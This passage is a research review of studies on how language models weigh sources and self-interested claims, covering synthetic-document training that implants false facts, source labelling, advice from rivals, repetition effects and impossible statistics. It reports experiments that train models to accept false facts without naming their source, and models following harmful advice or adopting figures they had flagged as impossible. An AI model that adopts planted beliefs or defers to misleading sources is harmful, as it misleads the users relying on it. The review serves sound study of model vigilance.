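Slocum and colleagues also rewrote their documents to change who appeared to be making the claims. One version cited well-known people and institutions, another cited believable fictional ones, and a third removed all names and affiliations. These changes made no difference to how well the models adopted the false facts.

That seems to conflict with the results of Krasheninnikov and colleagues, whose model did learn to favor one source. The difference may be that their sources contradicted other training text, so training rewarded the model for distinguishing them. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, every synthetic document supported the same false claim, so training didn't require the model to learn which sources to trust. Most published text about a forecaster's accuracy is probably more like the documents in Slocum's experiment, with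 many pages supporting the same claim and none contradicting it.

### Does the attribution survive?

A follow-up, *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026), bears more closely on whether a model remembers that somebody claimed something. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe any fact placed in a special field of the prompt. They counted an answer as belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning its source. The original model, Qwen3-8B, did this 9% of the time. When it acted on a false fact, it almost always attributed the fact to the prompt.

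They then trained the model on documents about other false facts. Each document had its own fact in the special field and was written as though that fact were true. On simple questions, the model treated facts it had never seen as its own knowledge 65% of the time after training on 100 facts, and 86% of the time after training on 10,000. It sometimes invented authorities to support these facts.

Sutradhar and Roger count an answer that names its source as a failure. For someone asking about a forecaster, though, "the company says it is 90% accurate" is a much better answer than "it is 90% accurate". Their results suggest that reading many flat assertions can quickly train a model to stop naming the source. But they designed the training to have this effect, and the fact was still in the prompt when the model answered. The result might differ for a claim that the model had to recall from pretraining.

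The model still named the prompt as its source more often for events after its training data ended, presumably because it knew nothing else about them. A start-up's latest accuracy figure would also be newer than the training data. If the same pattern holds for web searches, models may be better at attributing this year's claims than those they learned in training.

### Labelling training text with its source

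One way to preserve the source is to put it in front of every training document. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) did this with web addresses such as en.wikipedia.org. They included the addresses for the first 90% of pretraining and left them out of the last 10%, so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way did as well on a set of ten tests as one trained without addresses on 50% more text.

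The benefit was just as large when Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string. The strings still showed which documents came from the same site, and this information was enough to produce the benefit. A model could in principle learn that text marked with one random string is more reliable than text marked with another, as Krasheninnikov's did. Gao and colleagues therefore leave two explanations open. The model may learn to give priority to useful sources, or it may simply organize its knowledge better, without learning which sources are good.

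The labels also let researchers steer the finished model. It answered 61% of a set of common-sense questions correctly when the address of a trivia site came before the question, 55% with no address, and 54% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. Invented addresses such as factquizmaster.com also helped. The model had evidently connected certain kinds of address with correct answers, which is a kind of knowledge about reliability, and it used that knowledge to write what such a site would write.

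If Kalshi's web address came before a question about Kalshi's accuracy, a model that imitates sources would presumably praise that accuracy more, whereas one that weighs their reliability would endorse it less readily. The clearest evidence of weighing would be a model that relied less on what it had read on unreliable sites when answering questions with no address. Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested their model in this way, but Gao and colleagues did not.

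*Physics of Language Models* (2024) makes a stronger case that labels help a model choose what to learn. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the model retained much less of the useful text. Adding a marker to the useful documents, similar to a website's name, recovered some of the loss. The paper's conclusion is that models can detect which sites are rich in knowledge and learn more from them. However, Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a document's usefulness here depended on how often other documents covered the same subject, not whether they agreed with it. A forecaster who repeats one flattering figure on every page could therefore look useful.

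Later studies give little reason to think that labels teach a model to discount unreliable sources. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) labelled documents with a quality score based on how educational they were. A finely graded score sped up training about as much as web addresses did, but a three-level score had no noticeable benefit. If the main advantage came from knowing which documents to trust, even three levels should have helped a little. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025), which used artificial languages, found that models trained with labels were worse than others at working out a text's hidden structure from a short prompt, though they caught up with a longer one. The same weakness could affect answers to a short question such as "Is Kalshi accurate?", which gives the model very little to go on.

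### Reliability is not the same as interest

None of these experiments varied what a source stood to gain. Krasheninnikov, Li and their colleagues varied how well a source agreed with other text. Slocum and colleagues varied the plausibility of the claim, and the labelling studies varied the information given to the model about a document's origin or quality.

Sources aren't equally reliable on every subject, so a general reputation for reliability isn't a good enough guide to forecasters' claims about their own skill. If a model learned from Kalshi's routine pages, such as lists of report dates, that the company is reliable, it would extend the same trust to Kalshi's claim to beat Wall Street.

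To discount self-published claims correctly, the model would have to learn, more specifically, that companies' statements about their own merits hold up less often than their other statements. Hostile product reviews in pretraining text could teach this, and a version of Krasheninnikov's experiment in which the tags marked who profits from a statement could test whether models learn it. A model that learned the pattern from product reviews would still have to apply it to forecasters.

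## Do models allow for what a speaker stands to gain?

A prompt can include information about who profits from a claim, even if the model never learned this in training. Wu and colleagues ran three experiments, starting with a guessing game and ending with real advertisements, to test whether models use this information.

### Advice from interested parties

The game tests a simple kind of vigilance, which is treating deliberate advice differently from information that nobody meant to share. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more there are of one color than the other. The second player's pictures are harder but have the same answers. The second player makes a guess, sees a number from the first player, and can then revise the guess. That number is either advice or an answer that the second player has "spied". In the cooperative version, both players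 win if either is right. In the competitive version, only the player with more correct answers wins, so the first player has a reason to mislead.

When GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played with a copy of itself, they changed their answers less in response to advice than to spied answers, as people do. They also changed them less when the players were competing, and reacted to the rewards even more strongly than people. But asking the models to reason step by step made them move further towards the other player's number in every condition. In three of four cases they moved more than 60% of the way, while people moved 34% of the way towards advice and 37% towards spied answers. A large move towards a rival's advice is harder to justify than one towards a spied answer, which can be sensible because the first player had easier pictures.

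In their second experiment, Wu and colleagues used scenarios that Oktar and colleagues had tested on people. In each scenario, someone recommends a credit card, a house or a drug and may earn a bonus for doing so. Wu and colleagues asked ten models how good the recommended option was likely to be. Separately, they asked each model how trustworthy the speakers were and how much they stood to gain. They then put each model's ratings into Oktar's formula and checked how closely the predictions matched that model's judgments of the options.

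| Model | Correlation with the formula | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| o3-mini | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| o1 | 0.71 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.29 | 0.27 |

The four models at the top of the table came close to both the formula and the human answers. The small models did worse, and so did the three reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1), which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1's correlation with the formula was 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one. Someone who pastes a forecaster's brochure into a chatbot and asks whether to subscribe is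 in that user's position.

A correlation shows whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, but not whether they are equal. Suppose the formula gives four recommendations 20, 40, 60 and 80 points out of 100, and a model gives them 70, 75, 80 and 85. The correlation is 1, yet the model is 50 points too confident in the least trustworthy recommendation. GPT-4o's correlation of 0.91 therefore shows that it lowered its confidence in the right cases, but not that it did so by enough. The formula also takes the model's own trust ratings as given, so a model that trusted everyone too much could still appear consistent.

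### Real advertisements

The third experiment replaced the short scenarios with 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, for products ranging from internet privacy software to nutritional supplements. Wu and colleagues removed the brand names from the transcripts so the models couldn't rely on what they already knew about a product. Three models then rated the product's quality, the channel's trustworthiness and how much the channel gained from the deal.

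The models' quality ratings now barely correlated with the formula's predictions, with correlations from −0.01 to 0.19 across twelve combinations of model and prompt. Wu and colleagues then added a sentence asking the model to consider why the channel was recommending the product, "specifically paying attention to their intentions and incentives". This raised every correlation, eight of them by a statistically significant amount, but the highest was only 0.31. At that level, the formula accounts for about 10% of the variation in the model's ratings, compared with roughly 83% for GPT-4o in the earlier scenarios.

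Models seemed to do even worse when the advertisements were longer. With the extra sentence, GPT-4o's correlation in one version of the prompt was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero for the longest quarter. The correlation was higher for the shorter transcripts in ten of the twelve comparisons, and in the other two both correlations were practically zero. Wu and colleagues suggest that the additional detail distracts models from the speaker's motives. The long and short transcripts came from different advertisements, though, so something other than length could have contributed.

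These results don't quite show that the models believed the advertisements. A skeptical model that gave every sponsored product the same low rating would also show no correlation with the formula. Sponsors had paid all 300 channels, so the incentives may have varied too little to produce a high correlation. A model might also reasonably judge a product by the information about it in the transcript, which the formula ignores. Wu and colleagues similarly suggest that the models may have been considering how knowledgeable the speaker was. Without an independent measure of each product's quality, the experiment can't distinguish sensible judgments from credulous ones.

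The drop from short scenarios to advertisements still matters for claims of forecasting skill, because forecasters' websites are more like the advertisements. A typical site doesn't state what the company gains if readers believe its claims. But all the models in these experiments date from 2024 and early 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiments on the leading models of late 2026.

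### Acting on bad advice

Robinson and colleagues tested whether models act on bad advice, whereas Wu's models only had to give an opinion. They used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto goal squares but can't pull them back, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. One model played while another, which had the correct solution, gave advice. The researchers instructed the adviser to help the player in one condition and to make it fail in another. In both, they told the player only that the advice might or might not be useful. In a third condition, they warned the player that the adviser might be trying to mislead it.

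A player earned a point for solving a puzzle despite harmful advice, or for solving one with helpful advice after failing it alone. It lost a point for failing a puzzle despite helpful advice, or for failing one with harmful advice after solving it alone. Trials in which the advice made no visible difference, such as when the player solved a puzzle both alone and with help, did not count. The vigilance score is the average, which ranges from −1 to 1.

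| Player | Puzzles solved alone | Vigilance, no warning | Vigilance, warned |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 58% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 0.03 | 0.63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 28% | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 98% | −0.42 | −0.06 |

GPT-5's score could reflect either skill at telling good advice from bad or a tendency to distrust all advice. GPT-5 solved every puzzle alone, so helpful advice could not improve its results, and only the trials with harmful advice counted. A player that solved every puzzle alone and ignored all advice would have scored a perfect 1. A player that solved half the puzzles alone would score zero if it ignored all advice or followed all of it.

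Grok 4 Fast could solve 98% of the puzzles by itself, so it could have seen that the harmful advice was wrong, but it often followed the advice anyway. Across the five models, Robinson and colleagues found no significant relationship between skill at the puzzle and vigilance. If the same is true of forecasting, a model that predicts events well may still be poor at judging other forecasters' claims.

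The warning helped Gemini 2.5 Pro a great deal, helped GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast less, and made almost no difference to the other two models. The models also tended to write more reasoning when they resisted harmful advice, and less when the advice made them fail a puzzle they could solve alone. They may have stopped checking once they had a plan to follow.

Puzzle advice is easier to check than a forecaster's claim, because the player can trace where each move leads, while a model reading "94% accurate" usually has nothing to trace. The harmful adviser's goal was also to make the player fail, not to earn a commission or sell a subscription, so the experiment measures resistance to bad advice more than the ability to allow for a motive.

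### When sources disagree

Models often have to choose between a forecaster's figure and somebody else's. Schuster and colleagues studied such conflicts with 13 openly available models. They showed each model two tables about an invented person, building or product. The tables differed in only one detail, such as a date of birth, and the model had to choose which version was right. They measured how much the model's probabilities changed when they named a source for each table.

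Every model preferred a table with a named source to one without. Overall, government agencies ranked highest and newspapers second, ahead of private individuals and social media accounts. The models also favored newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Academic titles had only a weak effect. When Schuster and colleagues let the models answer that the question could not be settled, most models still usually picked a side, although the tables gave them little basis for doing so.

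For claims of forecasting skill, this ranking would sometimes help and sometimes hurt, because the type of publisher is a poor guide to who did the checking. It might favor the Federal Reserve Board economists who checked Kalshi's figures over Kalshi itself, although the experiment didn't include companies as sources. But it would also favor a newspaper that repeated Kurzweil's 86% figure over Luu, a blogger who graded the predictions himself.

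Repetition was enough to overturn the ranking. Schuster and colleagues paired a government agency's claim with a conflicting claim from social media accounts, then repeated the accounts' version in three ways.

| How the social media version appeared | Average shift in preference |
|---|---|
| In two tables, from two different accounts | 33.9 points |
| In two tables, both from the same account | 30.0 points |
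| In one table, naming both accounts | 6.2 points |

A second table from the same account adds no evidence, but it influenced the models nearly as much as a table from a new account. Naming two accounts above a single table adds a second source, but it barely influenced them. The models apparently responded to the repeated text, not to the number of people vouching for it. With two tables, all 13 models preferred the social media version to the government's.

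Asking the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained the four-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice. This training, combined with a prompt about credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by 79% in a comparison between a government source and no source, while keeping 73% of the model's original preference for the government source.

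A forecaster's boast can therefore gain weight without new evidence, just by appearing several times in a set of search results. If a model retrieves three pages that repeat Polymarket's 94.1% and one study with less flattering numbers, the repetition gives Polymarket's figure an unwarranted advantage. A search tool could remove exact copies, but a journalist's rewrite of a press release looks like a new page. Schuster and colleagues repeated whole tables word for word and didn't let the models reason step by step, so the effect may be weaker for paraphrases or for models that reason first.

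### Taking negotiators at their word

A politician who vows never to negotiate has a reason to sound more determined than they are. FutureSearch argues in *AI takes people at their word* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes overlooked this kind of incentive when forecasting.

One question was whether the US or Venezuelan government would confirm direct contact with the other by the end of 2025. President Trump had publicly cut off diplomatic outreach on October 6. Opus gave a 10% chance on the grounds that contact would require a dramatic reversal of his decision, though its reasoning also mentioned his history of abrupt reversals. Trump called Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on November 21, and both later confirmed the call. On another question, the speaker of Lebanon's parliament had declared a US-led initiative "collapsed", and Opus gave a 3% chance of direct talks between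 Israel and Lebanon, which began on December 3.

The best-documented case concerns a strike by Nigerian university lecturers. Their union had begun a two-week warning strike, and its president said at a press conference that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back". He also said that members would meet later to decide when to begin an indefinite strike. Opus paraphrased this second remark in its notes but left it out of its final reasoning. It put the chance of a new national strike lasting at least a week at 72%, and at 75% when FutureSearch ran it again. The union suspended the warning strike on October 22 and signed an agreement with the government in December.

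But Opus's explanation included reasons besides the threat: many union branches had voted to continue, and similar warnings had led to a strike of about eight months in 2022. A forecaster who had never read the threat might still have thought a strike likely.

The overall results give context for these stories. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes the full test, BTF-2, which has 1,417 questions from October 2025. Models research the questions using web pages saved before the outcomes were known. Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.131, the best of four leading models. The published breakdown of the scores implies that always forecasting the base rate would have scored about 0.198, so Opus's error was roughly a third lower.

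Liptay and colleagues had expert forecasters review 130 of its forecasts, selected because they had the worst scores or had done worst relative to FutureSearch's system. The experts found serious errors of strategic reasoning in 24. These included trusting a leader's public statements, relying too heavily on base rates after circumstances had changed, and failing to see a motive that nobody had stated. FutureSearch's *Claude can miss the motives of politicians* gives the example of a long-stalled environmental bill in Brazil. Opus gave it a 30% chance after 17 searches, none of which mentioned that Brazil was about to host a UN climate summit. The bill passed 12 days before the summit opened.

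Even a few such errors can noticeably worsen a forecaster's average score. On the Nigerian question, Opus's forecast of 72% received a Brier score of 0.52, while the 30% from FutureSearch's system received 0.09. If all 24 errors had hurt Opus's score that much, its average would have been worse by about 0.007. FutureSearch's system led Opus by 0.011 on the questions that both completed.

It is harder to tell whether Opus was too trusting in general, because reviewers who look only at bad forecasts will find the threats that turned out to be bluffs and miss the ones Opus was right to believe. A fair test would collect every question that involved a public threat or promise, then compare the probabilities Opus gave with how often people followed through. Liptay and colleagues took some precautions against hindsight, such as including questions on which their own system had done much better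 and keeping only errors that Opus repeated in a second run. But FutureSearch's remark that humans are clearly better at this rests on experts' opinions about what a good forecaster would have done, not on forecasts people made at the time.

FutureSearch also has something to gain, because it sells forecasts, and an account of a leading chatbot failing where its own system succeeds is good advertising. Everyone who wrote the paper works for the company, yet they declare no competing interests. FutureSearch did disclose its conflict when it criticized other companies' systems in 2024. It keeps the workings of its commercial system private, but it has released the questions, and the paper includes Opus's searches and reasoning for the Nigerian strike, so readers can check that Opus dropped the union president's second remark. The company's ranking of its own system deserves a larger discount.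 On its evaluation page, FutureSearch places that system first on its own tests, but reports strong though lower placings elsewhere, at 19th of 506 entries on ForecastBench and second of 284 in Metaculus's summer tournament for bots.

### Newer models

FutureSearch has since tested newer models on a different set of 2,386 questions. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.120, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.132 and GPT-6 Astra, set to low reasoning effort, scored 0.135. These scores can't be compared with the earlier 0.131 because the questions changed, and they measure overall accuracy rather than misplaced trust alone. According to FutureSearch, Opus 5's widest leads over the other models came mostly on questions where it correctly forecast that something was unlikely to happen by a deadline. This hints at improvement, since Opus 5 may give less weight to announced timetables, but it may just be better at estimating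 how often things run late.

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, offer more direct evidence. They had simulated users dispute the answers of seven models, sometimes to correct a real mistake and sometimes to push a false answer. They then separated how well a model told the two apart from how readily it gave way, using the formulas

d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

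Here H is the share of valid corrections the model accepted, F is the share of false ones it accepted, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Suppose one model accepts 90% of valid corrections and 50% of false ones, while another accepts 50% and 10%. Both have a d′ of about 1.28, so they distinguish valid corrections from false ones equally well. The second looks much safer if only accepted false corrections are counted, but it also rejects half the valid ones.

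Only the two GPT-6 models in the study were good at telling valid corrections from false ones. When users cited a source that the model couldn't look up, five of the seven models gave way more readily and four became worse at making this distinction. Basta and colleagues also tried instructing the models to change an answer only when a fresh look at the question or checkable evidence supported the change. This mostly changed how readily the models gave way, and it improved discernment in only one. Telling a model to be sceptical of forecasters could similarly lower its confidence in audited records as well as in advertisements.

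The users in that study had no stated motive. *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026) tests a case closer to that of a self-interested forecaster. Models used a company's customer records to decide whether a potential sale should go ahead. The records contained optimistic remarks by the sales representative, who had an incentive to see the deal approved, along with information that should have ruled it out. The remarks misled seven models from four providers in 87% to 97% of cases. Neither larger models nor explicit reasoning helped. Readers of a forecaster's website often lack the kind of evidence these models had for rejecting the claim.

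### Missing or unused?

These results may mean that models lack vigilance and give sensible answers only when a prompt resembles a psychology experiment. Alternatively, models may be able to allow for a speaker's motives but often fail to when the relevant facts are scattered through a long text or when the model is also doing another task.

For the more capable models, the second interpretation fits better. GPT-4o closely matched people's judgments of sixteen combinations of speaker and bonus, which it could hardly have done without some grasp of motives. A single warning raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's vigilance score in Sokoban from 0.03 to 0.63, so the model must already have been able to recognize bad advice. Opus 4.6 wrote down the remark that undercut the Nigerian union's threat and then ignored it.

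But the ability that models fail to use is probably also incomplete. In the YouTube experiment, the sentence about incentives left the models at 0.31 or below, when it should have brought them much closer to their earlier performance if they had only needed a reminder. Small models did poorly even in the short scenarios, and the Sokoban warning did not help Claude Sonnet 4 or DeepSeek-R1.

Some models also fail to use information about reliability that is stated outright. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) describes a test in which two reasoning models answered four-option multiple-choice questions. Each prompt gave the answer chosen by an "independent predictor" and the probability that the predictor was correct. The predictor's choice should have made no difference when that probability was 25%, which is no better than guessing, and should have ruled the option out when it was 0%. Both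 models moved substantially towards the predictor's choice in both cases. Confusion may explain part of the result at 0%, since a predictor that is always wrong is odd, but forecasters who do no better than chance are common.

Vigilance also includes accounting for a motive that no one has mentioned. A model that considers a forecaster's subscription income only when someone brings it up will be least vigilant with users who haven't thought of it themselves, and they are the ones who most need help.

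Users can partly compensate by asking the model about motives first. FutureSearch suggests having the model list what each person involved is trying to achieve, so the user can add anything it missed. For a forecaster's accuracy claim, a user could first ask who calculated the figure and who earns money if people believe it, then ask whether the forecaster is any good. Wu's results suggest this should help, but not that it will produce a discount of the right size.

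## Do precise statistics and technical language make models believe a claim?

Forecasters' websites often give an accuracy figure, the number of questions behind it and a sentence about method. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Amazon researchers Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested how much such details affect a model's judgment, and whether the effect depends on the numbers being possible. They ran over a million trials. Their six main models were Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4, and the open models Qwen3 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B Think.

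In each trial, the model read a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same number, and gave its own estimate. The number was the share of customers a start-up keeps, the revenue from each dollar of advertising, or the share of a county's population with a disease. In the most informative trials, an analyst disagreed with the other three sources, which were a senior colleague, an outside institution such as a bank, and a third party such as a customer. Pradhan and Goley varied how the analyst supported the estimate.

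| Version | Support for an estimate that 75% of customers stay |
|---|---|
| Bare claim | "My churn model", with no details |
| Method only | 18 months of sales records from 2,400 accounts, with a standard statistical correction |
| Method with valid statistics | The same, plus a 95% confidence interval of 72–78% |
| Method with impossible statistics | The same, plus an interval of 74.97–75.03% |
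| Misapplied jargon | Technical terms that don't suit the task, with or without a statistic |

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over many repeated samples, would include the true value about 95% of the time. With 2,400 customers and a result of 75%, the standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 2,400), or about 0.9 percentage points. The interval should extend 1.96 standard errors each way, from 73.3% to 76.7%, a width of about 3.5 points. The impossible interval is 0.06 points wide, which would require about 8 million customers.

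To measure how far the model's answer moved towards the analyst, Pradhan and Goley used the formula

SPI = (ŷ − c) / (a − c)

Here SPI stands for Source Preference Index, ŷ is the model's estimate, a is the analyst's estimate, and c is the average of the other sources' estimates. Suppose the other three sources say 45%, 48% and 45%, which average 46%, and the analyst says 75%. A model that answers 46% scores 0, one that answers 60.5% scores 0.5, and one that answers 75% scores 1.

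When the analyst was alone against the other three, replacing the bare claim with a description of the method and valid statistics raised the index by 0.445 on average. In the example, that would move the model's answer by about 13 percentage points. Impossible statistics worked nearly as well, with an average index of 0.51 compared with 0.56 for valid ones. Pradhan and Goley calculate that impossible statistics kept about 74% of the influence that valid statistics added to the description of the method. Misapplied jargon had little more effect than a bare claim.

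A precise number might have shifted the models' estimates without making them trust its source. To check, Pradhan and Goley asked the models which source they would rely on most, without asking for an estimate. Depending on the model, they chose the analyst with impossible statistics in 76% to 100% of trials, and the analyst with a bare claim in 7% to 36%.

### Could the models see that the statistics were impossible?

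Pradhan and Goley also showed each model the analyst's claim by itself and asked for a statistical review. The models criticized every valid claim too, so the researchers counted only the reviews that identified the specific flaw. All six models explained what was wrong with the customer-retention interval at least 95% of the time.

The other flaws were harder to spot. The marketing claim came from an experiment in 14 regions, half of which saw the advertising. A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as strong as the one observed. There are 3,432 ways to choose seven regions out of 14, so the smallest p-value the experiment could produce was about 0.0003, but the analyst reported 0.00003. No model caught the error in more than 23% of reviews.

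In the public-health scenario, the analyst reported a correlation of 0.97 between the model's results and clinical data. Pradhan and Goley calculate that measurement error should limit the correlation to about 0.75, but they also cite published correlations of up to 0.87, so 0.97 is perhaps better described as implausible than impossible. Five models usually caught the problem, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time.

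These differences matter because a model can only ignore a flaw it recognizes. An appendix gives how much of the four sources' total influence on each model's estimate came from the analyst, where 25% would mean equal influence. The averages across the six models follow.

| Scenario | Spotted the flaw when shown the claim alone | Influence, method only | Influence, valid statistics | Influence, impossible statistics |
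|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer retention | 95–100% | 42% | 60% | 47% |
| Marketing | 0–23% | 64% | 77% | 79% |
| Public health | 20–97% | 65% | 74% | 79% |

In the retention scenario, where the flaw was easiest to see, valid statistics increased the analyst's influence by 18 points and impossible ones by only 5. Opus 4.5 gave the impossible interval no extra weight. It named the analyst as the most credible source in 98% of trials with valid statistics, 94% with no statistics and 52% with impossible ones, so it often treated the impossible interval as a reason to doubt the analyst. The 74% figure combines this scenario with one in which the models mostly couldn't see the flaw, so it partly measures their lack of knowledge.

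The public-health results are stronger evidence that models can identify a problem with a claim but fail to take it into account. Five of the six models usually identified the problem when shown the claim alone, but in the thread, all six gave the analyst more influence with the suspicious correlation than with the valid one. Even in the retention scenario, no model's estimate gave the analyst less influence with an impossible interval than with no statistics. An impossible interval should reduce the analyst's influence because it suggests a mistake or a fabrication.

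In the retention scenario, Opus questioned the impossible interval in its written reasoning in 15% of trials, Haiku in 24% and Sonnet in 29%. After questioning it, Opus still endorsed the analyst 65% of the time, Haiku 77% and Sonnet 48%. In one trial, Opus called the interval "extraordinarily narrow", then described the analyst's figure as the most rigorous and adopted it exactly. These rates are approximate because another model classified the reasoning, and its labels agreed only moderately with a human's on what counted as questioning.

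People have a related weakness. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate two research summaries, one of which contained a meaningless equation from an unrelated paper. The equation raised the rating by 4.7 points out of 100. It added 6.6 points among graduates in the humanities and social sciences, but did not raise the rating among graduates in mathematics, science and technology. Eriksson suspects that the people it impressed lacked the mathematics to evaluate it. That explanation would fit the marketing scenario, but most of the models had the knowledge they needed in the public-health scenario.

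### What happens inside the models?

Pradhan and Goley looked for signs of the problem in the internal activity of Qwen and OLMo. They averaged the activity produced by threads with a suitable method, did the same for threads with misapplied jargon, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a probe, a direction in the model's activity that researchers can use to classify new threads. If a probe built from the retention threads also works on the public-health threads, the model must represent suitable methods similarly in both.

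The probes for method also worked on new scenarios. Given one thread of each kind from a new scenario, they ranked the two correctly 83% of the time in Qwen and 92% in OLMo, where guessing would give 50%. The probes for valid and impossible statistics did so only 52% and 56% of the time. But when the models saw the analyst's claim alone, the statistics probes separated the two kinds well, with average scores of 87% and 88%. Roughly, the models kept a general signal for analysis that looks sound when they read the thread, but their signal for impossible numbers faded once there were other sources to combine.

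"Faded" may be too strong, because the models may never have had one general signal for impossible numbers. The 87% and 88% count a consistently backwards probe as a success, and probes were often backwards when transferred between public health and the other scenarios. In OLMo, a probe trained and tested on retention threads still identified the impossible interval almost perfectly, so some signal remained, though the probe may have been detecting only the interval's unusual digits.

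A further experiment tested whether the models used the signal for method. Pradhan and Goley scrambled Qwen's internal representation of the analyst's supporting text, then restored it one layer at a time and measured how much of the original answer returned. Valid and impossible statistics produced nearly identical results. The supporting text strongly affected the answer when the analyst was alone, but had almost no effect when most of the other sources agreed. If the same is true of forecasting claims, technical detail will most help forecasters whom no one else supports.

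Training may explain part of this. Published statistics are nearly always consistent with each other, so a model gains little from learning to check them. Pradhan and Goley compared versions of OLMo from four stages of fine-tuning. The gap in influence between suitable methods and misapplied jargon grew from 0.44 to 0.61 on their index, but the gap between valid and impossible statistics grew only from 0.02 to 0.06.

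Pradhan and Goley acknowledge several limits. Every thread had the same four-source structure, and models might behave differently in messier conversations. Most of the internal analysis covers one model, with a partial repeat on a second. This analysis could also have missed indirect effects inside the model, or a signal for impossible numbers that was too complex for the probes to detect.

### Why didn't telling models to verify the numbers work?

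If models can spot a bad statistic but don't look for one, telling them to look should help. Pradhan and Goley tested three instructions. The first, to think critically, made no meaningful difference. The second told the models to verify that each source's statistics were consistent and to flag any that weren't. The third gave them a checklist of the kinds of error the researchers had planted, such as an interval too narrow for its sample. The researchers call the checklist deliberately unrealistic, because a real user wouldn't know which errors to list.

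The table gives the index for impossible statistics, followed by the index for valid ones.

| Model | No instruction | Told to verify | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 0.67 / 0.68 | 0.43 / 0.63 | 0.28 / 0.50 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 / 0.72 | 0.49 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 / 0.40 | 0.35 / 0.37 | 0.38 / 0.52 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.24 / 0.24 | 0.20 / 0.20 | 0.36 / 0.48 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 / 0.71 | 0.46 / 0.55 | 0.70 / 0.81 |
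| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.29 / 0.43 | 0.26 / 0.54 |

Telling the models to verify the statistics lowered their trust in valid ones in every case. Sonnet lost slightly more trust in the valid statistics than in the impossible ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that the instructions produced blanket scepticism, because no model substantially reduced its trust in impossible statistics without also losing trust in valid ones.

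That conclusion is fair for Sonnet's response to the second instruction but too harsh for some of the other results. Opus barely distinguished the two kinds of statistics at first, but after the same instruction it trusted the valid ones much more. The checklist widened the gap in all six models, from an average of 0.04 to 0.18, although it also raised trust in both kinds in Qwen and OLMo. As in the study by Basta and colleagues, caution and discernment should be measured separately.

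Pradhan and Goley think that the presence of other sources makes the models' ability to detect errors hard to reactivate. There may also be a simpler reason. When Pradhan and Goley asked the models to review single claims, the models found fault with every valid one. A model asked to review a thread will also find problems where there are none, and it would discount an honest forecaster's record as well as a fabricated one.

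Training may work better than instructions. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models real results from biology experiments and asked how likely a related hypothesis was to be true. Half the hypotheses were true. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked true hypotheses above false ones fairly well, but their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. They also overreacted to individual results. In a hypothetical example, a model might double its odds on a hypothesis after a result that justified raising them by only 40%.

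Telling the models that half of the hypotheses were true made their probabilities somewhat more realistic but their rankings worse. Igoe and colleagues then trained a smaller open model by scoring its probabilities against the outcomes, and the best version reached 0.177. They work for Edison Scientific, which trained the model, but have released the data, code and model for others to check. A version trained on two areas of biology gave realistic probabilities in a third but was much worse at ranking hypotheses there. A model trained to assess biology results might therefore need separate training on forecasters' records.

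Newer models may still struggle to apply an ability in a realistic setting. Zeevi, Jensen and Strome (2026), in *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation*, gave Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol a logic problem whose conditions could not all be met. When they stated the conditions directly, Opus 5 found the best-supported answer 96% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 90%. When they rewrote the conditions as reports from different laboratories, Opus 5 often preferred an answer that fitted the expected biology. GPT-5.6 Sol was less affected.

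### Did it matter who had a stake?

Pradhan and Goley also varied whether sources disclosed a conflict of interest. Disclosure made the models rely on the analyst slightly more, which is the wrong direction. It moved the index by only 0.018 on average, and by 0.056 when the analyst was alone. Describing the authority figure as senior made no difference.

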